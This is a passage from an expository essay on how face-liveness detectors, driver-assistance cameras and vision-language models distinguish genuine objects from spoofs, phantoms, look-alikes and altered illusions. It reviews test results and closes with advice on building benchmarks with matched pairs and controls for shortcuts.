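NIST originally meant to keep all the attack types secret so that developers wouldn't tune their algorithms to them. It later named only those that several developers could already detect well, so the results for the named types alone give too favourable an impression. NIST chose attacks that were already public, so developers could have prepared for the undisclosed types too.

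The zoomed pictures show that some of the algorithms were relying on the frame of the photograph or tablet, or on the hands holding it. These are usually visible in the ordinary pictures, so anyone looking could tell that they show a picture of a face. In the zoomed pictures they are out of view, and every algorithm did worse. One algorithm from Alice Biometrics accepted none of the ordinary pictures but isn't among the ten best on the zoomed ones, so it must have accepted about 6% or more of those. A visible frame is a good sign of a spoof, but it has nothing to do with the face, and it disappears when the view changes. The classifier that rejects façades because one builder painted them all white has the same weakness.

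Ngan and colleagues also tested 27 of the algorithms on evasion, where a person tries to avoid being recognised. They could reuse the impersonation pictures because imitating somebody else also hides the attacker's own identity. An algorithm from CyberLink accepted 1% of the silicone-mask pictures when set to detect impersonation, and 60% of the same pictures when set to detect evasion. The masks must therefore have differed visibly from real faces in nearly all of these pictures, but the evasion function didn't make good use of the difference.

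Combining algorithms gives further evidence that they leave information unused. Ngan and colleagues added the scores that four of the more accurate algorithms gave each picture, and the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. All four had received the same picture, so the gain can't have come from a better view.

Video helped some algorithms and not others. For 747 videos, 79 of them showing impersonation attacks, NIST also had a still picture from the same session. On the impersonation attacks, one algorithm from STCON accepted 9% of the stills but 3% of the videos, while one from CyberLink accepted 3% of both. With so few attacks, these percentages are rough. An uneven gain is to be expected, since later frames from a fixed camera may add little to the first.

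### Newer tests of attack detectors

The US Department of Homeland Security has since run its own tests with volunteers and smartphones. In an earlier round, two passive systems and two "active" systems, which ask the user to do something such as blink, stopped every attack. But another system accepted 88% of the attacks with screens and printouts, compared with a median of 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

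The newest results, from March 2026, cover six active and twelve passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports how many of them met the department's minimum standards.

| | Active systems (6) | Passive systems (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected few enough genuine users | 2 | 8 |
| Accepted few enough attacks | 3 | 1 |

Paravision made the only passive system that stopped enough attacks. It accepted 1.7% of them and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. The other eleven passive systems all missed the standard for attacks, though a Paravision executive took the company's result as a sign that passive systems are no longer the weaker option. One active system accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. Idemia's active system was the only one of its type to meet every minimum requirement.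 It accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average.

A system can be better at blocking some types of attack than others. The department sorted the attacks into classes A, B and C. Aware says its passive system blocked every attack in class C, but Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* lists it among the systems that missed the overall standard, so it must have accepted too many attacks in class A or B.

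In the same programme, systems that match a selfie to an identity document did considerably better than attack detectors. Of the 16 matching systems tested, 10 met every minimum, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Vendors seem to have become better at identifying a face than at detecting whether a live person is in front of the camera.

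A detector can also fail by treating real people as fakes. Howard and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers with three smartphone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detectors. The vendors had set the detectors to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine kept this rate below 3% on every phone. Only four did so when volunteers followed on-screen instructions instead, and only one did in a dim enclosure with at most 20 lux of light.

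One detector rejected almost nobody in office light, but in the dim enclosure it rejected 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22. In Goldman's terms, only R, the relation between the camera and the face, had changed. The experiment measured only how often the detectors rejected real people, so it doesn't show how many spoofs they would accept in dim light.

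### Attacks that the detector has not met before

A detector in use may meet cameras, rooms and kinds of spoof that were missing from its training pictures. Researchers have made much more obvious progress with new cameras and rooms than with new spoofs. They usually train a detector on some public collections of pictures and test it on another. *CPG-PAD* (2026) reports a test with two training collections, in which a method from 2020 had an average error of 23.9%, one from 2024 had 5.6%, and the paper's own method had 2.5%. These figures are the mean of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. On an easier test with three training collections, *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports a mean error of 3.74%, compared with 4.02% for its nearest rival.

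Most of these collections contain the same few kinds of spoof, so a low error on them doesn't guarantee a low error on a new kind. *CPG-PAD* therefore also uses a collection with fourteen types of attack, training on thirteen and testing on the one left out. *Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* reports that errors on a simpler collection were higher for unknown attacks than in two easier tests. But the best earlier method still had an average error of only 0.83% on the unknown attacks, so an unknown attack isn't always difficult to detect.

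In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested a spoof they believe nobody had studied before, an elastic mask with a photographic image of a face on it. They collected 3,760 genuine pictures of 100 people and 51,218 pictures of 28 masks, then ran five existing detectors on them without further training. The table gives the error rates for masks worn by people, at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

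| Detector | Mask worn on the face | Mask worn on the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 28.4% |

Each figure is an average over four versions of the detector, which differed only in which of four older public picture collections was left out of their training. For GACD, the standard deviation was about 21 points for masks on the face and 32 for masks on the back of the head, so some versions must have performed well on the masks and others very badly. The operator of a single version would have no way to know how well it performed on masks before they appeared.

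The real error rates could be higher than these, because finding the threshold at which the two errors are equal requires scores from the new masks, and an operator who has never seen such a mask doesn't have them.

People would probably do better in some of these cases. Most would notice at once that a mask stretched over the back of somebody's head has no nose to support it and has hair underneath. But FLIP and LMFD had more trouble with masks worn on the front, and it is harder to guess how well people would do with a mask that fits the face, especially in a single small picture. In person, they could look at the edge of the mask or ask the wearer to speak.

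### Phantoms on the road

A car's driver-assistance system has to distinguish a pedestrian from a picture of one. Nassi and colleagues tested this in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). According to *Ghost Attack* (2026), they projected flat images of things such as pedestrians and road signs into a car's surroundings, and the car's vision system treated them as real, solid objects. One of their test cars, a Tesla Model X, braked for a projected pedestrian.

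Earlier attacks on such systems had needed detailed knowledge of the software. *MobilBye* (2019) examined whether a simpler attack would work, using a commercial product, Mobileye, instead of a classifier trained for the experiment. Phantoms work differently from adversarial examples. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points out that phantoms exploit what the model is supposed to do. A lane-keeping system is meant to respond to things that look like lane lines, as projected ones do.

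Whether a human driver would be fooled depends on the phantom. The lane lines in that experiment looked authentic to people as well as to the camera, so the system's mistake could be excused as one a person would have made too. That excuse doesn't cover the attack in *bAdvertisement* (2022), which hides a road sign in a printed advertisement where drivers wouldn't notice it but a driver-assistance system would respond to it. A person who did notice the sign would presumably realise that the authorities don't post speed limits in advertisements.

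For pedestrians, the missing information is depth. *Ghost Attack* argues that cars and face recognition systems can both mistake a flat picture for a solid object. It also claims that, without proper defences, cameras become more susceptible to good fakes as their resolution rises. This may be true of detectors that accept an object more readily the more detail it has, but, as explained earlier, extra detail can't make the best possible detector worse.

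Nassi and colleagues also designed a check that needs no new sensor. It uses the camera image to examine an object's light, surface, surroundings and apparent depth. If the check works, the image already contained enough information to distinguish many phantoms from real objects, and the cars were not using that information.

Depth measurements wouldn't distinguish a projected lane line from a painted one, because both are flat. A system would need other cues, such as the projected line brightening the road or falling across a passing car. A map might not be conclusive either, since road crews often move lane lines.

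*PHANTOM* (2025) examines pictures that use perspective to look solid from a particular position. In a driving simulator, they fooled the vehicle's detector every time from 7 to 8 metres away in sunny or cloudy weather, and 50% to 100% of the time from slightly shorter distances in the evening and at night. These rates may not hold outdoors, because a simulator can't reproduce every feature of a real camera and street. At 30 mph, a car covers 7 metres in about half a second, which leaves little time to see the picture from an angle that reveals it is flat.

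### The wall painted as a road

On 14 March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober posted a video called "Can You Fool a Self-Driving Car?" that compared a Tesla Model Y, which drives by camera, with a Lexus fitted with a Luminar lidar system. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long they take to return. Several of the six tests used a dummy child, and the conditions included fog, jets of water and dazzling lights. In the last test, Rober blocked the road with a foam wall painted to look like the road and landscape behind it. According to The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*, the Tesla went through the wall without slowing down. The Lexus avoided a collision in all six tests.

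Tesla supporters quickly disputed the test. Futurism reports that one of them, the YouTuber Kevin Paffrath, accused Rober of switching off Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, just before the crash. Rober then released footage in which Autopilot disengages 17 frames before impact, and wrote in a post quoted by Sportskeeda (2025) that he hadn't touched the brake or accelerator. Electrek concluded that Autopilot had been active and had disengaged itself less than a second before the crash, as it had reportedly done in other crashes.

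The disengagement matters less than the argument about it suggests. If the video ran at 30 frames a second, the 17 frames between disengagement and impact lasted 0.57 seconds. At 40 mph, the car would have been about 10 metres from the wall, and even hard braking from that speed takes roughly 20 metres. So the car was already too close to stop when Autopilot switched off, whatever the reason.

Other complaints are harder to dismiss. EarlyGame's *Like in a Cartoon* (2025) notes that Autopilot came on at 39 mph in the original video and at 42 mph in the later footage, which suggests that Rober drove at the wall more than once. If so, viewers can't tell how many runs there were or whether they all ended the same way. NDTV's *YouTuber Puts Elon Musk's Tesla's Autopilot Mode To Crash Test* (2025) reports that some critics also accused him of having ties to a lidar company. Such ties would be a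 reason for someone independent to repeat the test, but they wouldn't change what the car did in the footage.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars at Brad Ideas (2025), objected that Rober should have tested the current state of the art rather than basic Autopilot, which nobody should expect to cope with a painted wall. A reader replied that many existing Teslas aren't new. Both points seem right. The video is evidence about a system many people were using in 2025, but not about the best a camera-only car could do then, and still less about what one can do now. In *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), the OECD's incident monitor was also cautious, classing the crash as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody was hurt.

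The Tesla's software may have classified the wall as open road, or it may have detected an obstacle without enough confidence to brake. As with the squiggles and blurred pictures described earlier, behaviour alone doesn't show which fault occurred.

A human driver might well have been fooled from a distance, but probably not all the way to the wall. As with a barn painted on a flat board, movement would show that the picture was flat, because everything on the wall grows at the same rate as the car approaches. The edges of the wall would also start to stand out. A moving camera receives this information too, so even a camera-only system probably had enough information to tell the wall from a road, at least in the last few seconds.

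Lidar makes the problem much easier. A pulse that hits the wall returns from the wall's distance, whatever picture is on it, while a pulse sent down an open road returns from much further away or not at all. This makes a painted wall easier to tell from the real thing with lidar than a façade with a full three-dimensional front. But Rober's test doesn't show exactly how much the lidar contributed, because the Lexus and the Tesla also had different software. A cleaner comparison would run one car at the wall with its lidar on and then off.

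### Decoys

Armies build replicas to attract an enemy's attention. In 1944, a US Army unit used inflatable tanks to mislead German forces about where its troops were. No automated system was involved, so this shows only what German observers believed. Accounts of more recent decoys often have the same limitation. A missile may have hit a dummy launcher, but if a person picked the target from a drone's video, the hit is evidence about that person's judgement. It would be evidence about machine recognition only if someone also reported how the software had classified the dummy.

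Lidar would be less useful against an inflatable tank than against Rober's wall, because the tank has roughly the right shape from every side. A thermal camera could tell the inflatable from a real tank with a warm engine, but perhaps not from one whose engine has been off all night.

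## Benchmarks built from look-alikes and replicas

Unlike a single test such as Rober's drive at a painted wall, benchmarks can measure how often a system mistakes copies for real things, because they are fixed collections of test items with known answers. Some consist of toys, drawings or counterfeit goods. Others use replicas in a looser sense, such as a picture that looks like a famous optical illusion but isn't one.

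### Real animals, toys and drawings

Cohen and colleagues' collection, RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"), has about 1,200 pictures from search engines and public image collections. Roughly 500 show real things and 700 show look-alikes, in 16 categories such as cat, alligator, spider, car and house. The look-alikes are toys, statues, drawings, and things that resemble the object by chance, such as a cloud that looks like a dog.

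CLIP reached 81% accuracy across all the categories with its best pair of opposing phrases, "a photo of a real cat" and "an image of an object that looks like a cat". When the first phrase was only "cat", accuracy fell to 58%, about what a program would get by always answering "look-alike".

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the distinction in CLIP's embeddings. For each category k, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes and subtracted the average for the real things:

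$$d_k = \bar{e}_{\text{look-alike},k} - \bar{e}_{\text{real},k}$$

Averaging these differences over many categories gives a direction in embedding space that points from real things towards look-alikes. To test cats, the researchers computed this direction from only the other 15 categories. They called a picture a look-alike if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the direction reached a threshold. This method was 88% accurate and needed no phrase. When they instead moved the embedding of a single phrase along the direction and compared pictures with the result, accuracy was about 95%.

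So CLIP's encoder captures much of the difference, but the comparison with ordinary phrases loses it. A different final step on the same features recovers it, as with the networks whose features still distinguished ten classes after learning only five labels. The 95% is probably a little high, because Cohen and colleagues seem to have picked the threshold and shift size that worked best on the pictures they were scoring.

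It is less certain that the direction represents genuineness, because look-alikes can differ from real objects in other ways. A drawing differs from a photograph in every part of the picture, and a statue often stands on a plinth. Leaving out the category under test, such as cats, excludes cues specific to that category, but not cues that look-alikes of every kind share. Cohen and colleagues varied the material, colour, texture, viewpoint and lighting to reduce such cues, but they don't mention varying the background.

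A search experiment on other pictures gives the direction some independent support. When the query was only the name of a category, 23% of the top five results from a collection of 12 million web pictures showed the real thing. Shifting the query away from look-alikes raised this to 78%. Crowd workers judged these results but didn't take the original test, so there is no human score to compare with the 81%. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may need less help.

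### Altered illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two red circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small black circles looks bigger than the one surrounded by large ones. If someone redraws the picture so that the circle that looks bigger really is bigger, the new picture still resembles the original, but "they are the same size" is now the wrong answer.

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) call the redrawn version a fake illusion. They made 28 genuine and 28 fake illusions of 14 types, and a control version of each without the elements that cause the illusion, such as the black circles. They asked the models how the figure in each picture actually is and how it appears. They also asked 52 people the same questions about a sample of the pictures.

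| Both questions right | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 75% | 61% | 62.5% |
| Fake illusions | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Controls for the fake illusions | 52% | 12% | 100% |

The human column gives the share of pictures for which people's most common answers were right. For the models, the last two rows cover only illusions whose genuine version the model got right, which leaves 21 pictures for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5.

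In the first row, GPT-4o scores higher than people on the real illusions. It also usually gave the textbook answer to the fake ones, so Shinozaki and colleagues suspect that it reproduced a memorised answer instead of using the image. The controls support this for GPT-4o, which got 11 of 21 right without the familiar surroundings and 3 of 21 with them. Memorisation explains much less of Claude 3.5's errors, since it still failed on 15 of its 17 controls. It may tend to answer that similar shapes are the same, or it may have been unable to compare their sizes.

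Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, ran a larger version with 27 illusions and 15 models, altering each picture by ten different amounts. A model scored only if it correctly answered both a question such as "are they the same?" and its opposite. GPT-5 got 92% of the original illusions right but only 4% of the altered ones. On controls, which lack the illusions' familiar surroundings, its score fell from 97% to 52%. The drop was about twice as large with the surroundings, which again suggests that they triggered a remembered answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got only 11% of the altered controls right, so its main problem seems to be poor vision.

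A model's average score over original and altered illusions doesn't show how it did on each kind. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48%, but Haiku scored 46% on the originals and 51% on the altered ones.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore what they knew and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score then rose by 64 points for altered pictures and fell by 84 for originals. They take the rise as a sign that GPT-5 can see the differences, but a model that merely switched its default answer from "same" to "different" would show much the same pattern. It is also puzzling that GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls fell from 70% to 25% as the alterations grew, since a bigger difference should be easier to see. People noticed the change about 95% of the time once it was large enough.

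More recent systems do much better with help. A competition at the CVPR 2026 conference used both original and altered illusions. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, report that models overwhelmingly treated an illusion as real whether or not it had been altered. They gave a model tools for drawing lines, cropping, comparing regions side by side and isolating colour channels. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, instead processed each picture to weaken the misleading surroundings, passed it to Claude Opus 4.6 and took the majority answer from five attempts. Their method scored 90.5% on 630 test pictures and came second.

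The altered pictures therefore contain enough information for a current model to get most of them right. But the designers knew that every picture would be an illusion, and Zha and colleagues chose the processing to suit each type. Extra marks don't always help. When Sun and colleagues added grids and alignment marks to size illusions, 12 of their 15 models did worse.

The newest results come from *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended thinking, on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. On the controls that contained a real 10% difference, for example in length or brightness, Haiku without thinking chose the correct side 77% of the time, and the other three set-ups did so 99% or 100% of the time. Claude 3.5 had mostly failed on pictures of this kind.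 However, Watanabe put the real differences only in drawings without the misleading surroundings, so the new models weren't tested on the combination of the two, which GPT-5 failed on.

The models still gave the textbook answer to some figures after Watanabe had altered them to remove the illusion. People see a white triangle in the Kanizsa figure, although none is drawn, because notched discs seem to mark its corners. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which should make the triangle disappear, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers. Watanabe didn't test people on these drawings and relied on older studies for what they would see.

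### Shadows, reflections and floating objects

Altered photographs can look right at first and still break the laws of physics. An added object may cast no shadow, or a mirror may not reflect something in front of it. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 500 computer-generated scenes. Each scene has one correct picture and ten versions with one fault each, such as a shadow pointing the wrong way, a missing reflection or an object floating above its support.

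Three small open models were trained on 300 of the scenes and tested on others. The task was to decide whether a picture was faulty, name the fault, mark the affected region and explain the problem. Accuracy alone would be misleading because there were ten faulty pictures for every correct one, so a program that always answered "faulty" would be right 91% of the time. Before training, LLaVA-1.5, one of the three models, was right 88% of the time but labelled only 2% of the correct pictures as correct.

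Esfahani and colleagues therefore use a score called macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the pictures deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels equally, so the rare "correct picture" label counts as much as any other. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's scores after training.

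| Test pictures | Faulty or not | Which fault |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes | 94.8% | 64.0% |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 86.7% | 52.4% |
| Faults made by a new method | 77.9% | 40.8% |
| People, on new scenes | 96.0% | 82.0% |

The third row is the main control for editing traces. One can make a shadow point in the wrong direction either by changing the lighting or by computing the shadow under a different light and pasting it into the picture. The model was trained on only one of these methods and tested on the other. If it had learned how shadows work, the change of method shouldn't have mattered much. The fall from 64.0% to 40.8% suggests that it had partly learned to detect marks left by the first method.

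Esfahani and colleagues took several other precautions. They used the same random settings for the correct and faulty versions of a scene, and their two methods change similar areas of the picture by similar amounts. They also compared the two versions pixel by pixel to look for unintended changes. They admit that some traces remain. For instance, removing the dark line where an object touches the floor can leave a bright rim.

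In an earlier pilot, LLaVA-1.5 caught 98% of the missing contact shadows but only 39% of the missing reflections. The bright rim might explain why the contact shadows were so easy, though they might be easier to spot even without it. The three human raters judged 220 pictures, all from the standard test, so their results can't show whether faults made by the new method are simply harder to see. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so these scores don't show how well the best current systems understand shadows.

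### Printed tools and counterfeit goods

Datasets of physical replicas are smaller or less open. For *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025), Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi used a robot arm to photograph ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above. Eight open models described each object in a few words. The best model's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human descriptions, fell from 1.43 on the real tools to 0.60 on the printed objects. One model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and another described a plastic bolt as a firearm.

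The models never had to say whether anything was fake, despite the paper's title. The two sets aren't matched pairs, since the real set includes tweezers and a multimeter while the printed set is mostly nuts and bolts. The models might have had trouble with real nuts and bolts too. The comparison is also imprecise because each set has ten objects and scores vary widely from one object to the next.

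Counterfeit goods come closer to Goldman's façades, because their makers want buyers to mistake them for the real product. In *Deep neural network-based detection of counterfeit products from smartphone images*, Garcia-Cotte, Mellouli and colleagues (2024) report 99.71% accuracy on one manufacturer's garments, excluding the 3.06% of cases the system declined to judge. Out of 10,000 garments, it would decline about 306 and get about 28 of the rest wrong. Most of the paper's authors work for Cypheme, which built the system, so an independent test would be more convincing. The 99.71% figure also combines false acceptances with false rejections.

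A general-purpose model can sometimes tell a replica from the real thing by looking up what to check. One task in *AgentVista* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, is to judge whether a pair of Dior trainers is real and give at least two visual reasons. Gemini 3 Pro found authentication guides and photographs on the web and correctly called the shoes fake. Its searches covered the stitching and lettering on the tongue, which the answer key mentions, and a size sticker inside the shoe, which isn't among the key's main cues. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence, and a request to authenticate shoes may suggest that something is wrong with them.

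Some manufacturers print packaging with a fine random pattern that is meant to be hard to copy. In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns* (2021), the fakes looked very much like the originals, and even a microscope showed only minor differences. *Mobile authentication of copy detection patterns* (2021) found that phone pictures were enough to detect four types of copied pattern, even with a classifier trained without any fakes. That result may not extend to better copies.

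### Who can tell the items apart

Whether a mistake on these benchmarks counts against a system depends partly on whether people would make it too. The items fall roughly into four groups.

| Who can tell | Examples |
|---|---|
| People, at a glance | Most toys, statues and drawings in RoLA; green plastic tools; illusions with a large alteration |
| People, on inspection | Counterfeit trainers; wrong shadows and missing reflections |
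| Instruments only | The best copies of printed security patterns |
| Nobody, from the image | No items in these benchmarks |

The boundaries between groups are rough, because most of these studies didn't limit how long people could look and because an item's group depends on the picture. A plastic hammer that looks fake in a sharp photograph might pass for real in a small, blurred one, and somebody holding it would notice its weight immediately.

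People notice both a resemblance and the fact that it is only a resemblance, but the second takes a moment, even with items they can tell at a glance. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Susan Wardle and others in which the brain first responded to an object that happened to look like a face as if it were one, then corrected itself within about a quarter of a second.

A model could classify a look-alike correctly because it misses the resemblance. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, studied objects made to look like animals. People readily see such objects as animal-like, but neural networks did so only after training that explicitly included them. A network that doesn't detect a cow-shaped mug's resemblance to a cow would pass a test of only whether the mug is a real cow, without having overcome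 the difficulty the mug poses for people.

*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) includes a task that could also count among the items people can tell apart on inspection. A model sees an object made of several simple shapes, then a second picture in which the whole object has moved or turned. In half the cases, one of the shapes has also shifted relative to the others, and the model must say whether the object is still the same. The human evaluator was right every time, while no model was clearly better than guessing. The models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, are now old.

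### Fakes that look identical

None of these benchmarks includes a genuine object and a replica that give the same image. Berman and Deng come close in a version of their task where the two pictures of an unchanged object are identical pixel for pixel, apart from some unrelated shapes nearby. But the right answer for that pair is "the same object", so a system doesn't have to tell the pictures apart. *Certified Interface Aliases* includes pictures that require different answers, but they become identical only in preprocessing.

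Suppose a benchmark contained 100 matched pairs of barns and perfect façades, with identical images in each pair. A deterministic program that sees only the image would label both members of each pair the same way and score 50%. A system that scores 100% must be using something other than the image, such as the file names or the order of the examples.

With real photographs, the two images in a pair would differ slightly because of noise. Random guessing on the 200 photographs would score 60% or more only about three times in 1,000, so even a score of 60% would need an explanation other than chance. If the photographer took all the barns in the morning and all the façades in the afternoon, the angle of the light would distinguish them. The system might also have seen these photographs, with their labels, during training.

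Alternatively, the façades may have been imperfect, and the system may have detected timber grain that people can't see from the road. The items would then belong in the "instruments only" group. A leak could produce the same score, but photographing the same buildings again at another time of day, with a different camera, would help tell the two explanations apart, because the grain would still be there without the morning light.

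### Backgrounds, repeated objects and memory

The same doubts apply to high scores on replicas that people can detect. In a dataset of counterfeit handbags, the real bags might all come from a shop and the fakes from a police store, and a classifier could then tell them apart by their backgrounds. *SpotTheFake* (2020) describes a recording set-up meant to keep a model from learning the lighting. Tavella and colleagues went further and removed the background around each object before giving the images to the models.

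The *SpotTheFake* collection has more than 200,000 images, but they come from short video clips, and neighbouring frames of a clip are nearly the same. If a developer puts some frames of a bag in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier can label the test frames correctly by memorising that bag and its label, without learning how fakes differ from genuine bags. Testing it only on bags that are not in the training set would prevent this.

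A classifier might also have learned to reject anything unusual. In *FLORIDA*, Borji (2023) collected 795 genuine images that look fake, and two AI models did poorly on them. A test whose genuine objects all look ordinary would miss this fault.

Memorisation is harder to rule out when the test items come from the web. CLIP was trained on captioned web pictures, which may have included some of the RoLA toys with the word "toy" in the caption. New drawings and computer-generated scenes avoid this problem, but Watanabe's results show that a model can still have memorised the type of figure. Memorisation can also raise one score while lowering another, as it seems to have done for GPT-5 on the original and altered illusions.

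In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, the psychologists Boger and Firestone (2026) removed many of these cues at once by using "visual anagrams". These are pictures made with an image generator that look like one thing one way up and something quite different when turned. The same picture might show a dog or a boot, so its colours and textures can't explain a difference in how people respond. This wouldn't work for barns and façades, because they differ in whether they have a back wall, and turning a picture doesn't change that. But it could show whether a model that separates animals from objects relies on more than fur and colour.

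## What an evaluation protocol should test

A high score is evidence of recognition only if the test measures recognition, and many AI benchmarks offer little evidence of what they measure. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test's results support claims about the ability it is supposed to test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78% defined the ability they meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

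Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks for the same ability rank models alike. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format ranked models more alike than benchmarks on the same subject did. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may have failed to notice that the text doesn't contain the answer. Similarly, a model that calls a façade fake may have detected the missing back wall, or it may call most things fake.

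### Stating the claim

A protocol should begin with the claim, because the claim determines what belongs in the test. "The system recognises barns" is too vague, because it doesn't mention any conditions. A better version would be:

> The system distinguishes barns from the other farm buildings and the painted boards in this county, using one colour photograph taken from the road in daylight.

This claim specifies the kind of object, the sensor, the deployment environment and the replicas that the system should reject. A claim about an individual object would need different test items, such as the copy of Maria's car. Bean and colleagues also recommend stating what a benchmark leaves out. Here, that would include photographs taken at night and façades with a full three-dimensional front.

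### Listing the replicas and who might supply them

The tester then lists the replicas the system could encounter. Who supplies them affects how common they are and whether they will improve after the system starts detecting them.

| Supplier | Example | How to collect test items |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | A house with barn-like doors | Sample buildings at random from the county |
| Someone with another purpose | A film set | Search for them, since a random sample would contain few |
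| An opponent | A board put up to claim a grant | Pay people to try to fool the system on a fixed budget |

A web search for "fake barn" is easier than any of these, but it mostly finds fakes that somebody has already noticed.

The tester should also decide how many attempts an opponent gets. If each new design has an independent 10% chance of fooling the system, an opponent who tries ten has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once.

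Building full-size replicas is expensive, so testers may prefer computer-generated pictures. *RealityBench* (2026) compared 22 models on synthetic pictures and real photographs in three tasks, such as reading a tape measure. Models that did well on the synthetic pictures tended to do well on the photographs, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.79. Synthetic façades may therefore be good enough to compare systems roughly, but they are poorly suited to estimating how many real façades a system will accept.

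### Checking whether the photographs differ

The tester needs to check whether the photographs contain anything that distinguishes façades from barns before attributing accepted façades to a flaw in the classifier. If the photographs contain no such difference, the total variation limit applies and no classifier can do better.

A tester can check whether the photographs contain usable information for telling barns from façades by training several different classifiers on most of the barns and façades and testing them on the rest. The tester can also ask people who build film sets to study the photographs for as long as they like. If any classifier or person reliably tells new barns from new façades, the photographs contain that information. If all of them fail, the information probably isn't there, but a better classifier might still find it.

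An evaluation protocol should measure how much the test pictures differ from the training pictures in the model's internal representation, as well as asking people whether they look the same. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the results of a model called LeWorldModel in a simulated pair of rooms. The test used an imitation of the original simulation that was hard to tell from it by eye. But in the model's internal representation, the imitation's pictures were 25 times further from the training pictures than the training pictures were from one another. The difference in drawing style alone explained three runs in which the model had seemed to fail. The researchers now measure this distance before every evaluation and withhold the success rate if the distance is too large.

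A barn test needs a similar check. If the tester photographs the real barns but generates the façades by computer, a system may tell them apart by image style, and its score then won't measure whether it can distinguish barns from façades on a road.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a picture of a genuine object and a picture of its replica, taken under the same conditions so that the system can't use the light or the background to tell them apart. The tester should count how often the system gets both pictures in a pair right. A system that labels both real and replica barns as barns gets half of the pictures right but none of the pairs, and a system that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

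Even carefully chosen pairs of objects and replicas can contain clues that have nothing to do with the objects. Tests of vision-language models often contain such clues, because the question itself can reveal the answer.

- Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. A small text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions beat radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark.
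- *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy without pictures on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams.
- In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% without pictures on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout and five options.

Asadi and colleagues gave models questions about pictures without the pictures. The models scored much lower when told to guess than when the missing picture was not mentioned. A tester who tells a model that there is no picture may therefore underestimate how well it can answer from the question alone.

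Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a stricter check. They train a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions and answers, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until they have scored every question. On two visual benchmarks, the training raised the model's score by 17.9 and 13.1 points. The model could exploit patterns in the answers. For example, 64 of the questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera mentioned books, and books were the right answer in 60 of them.

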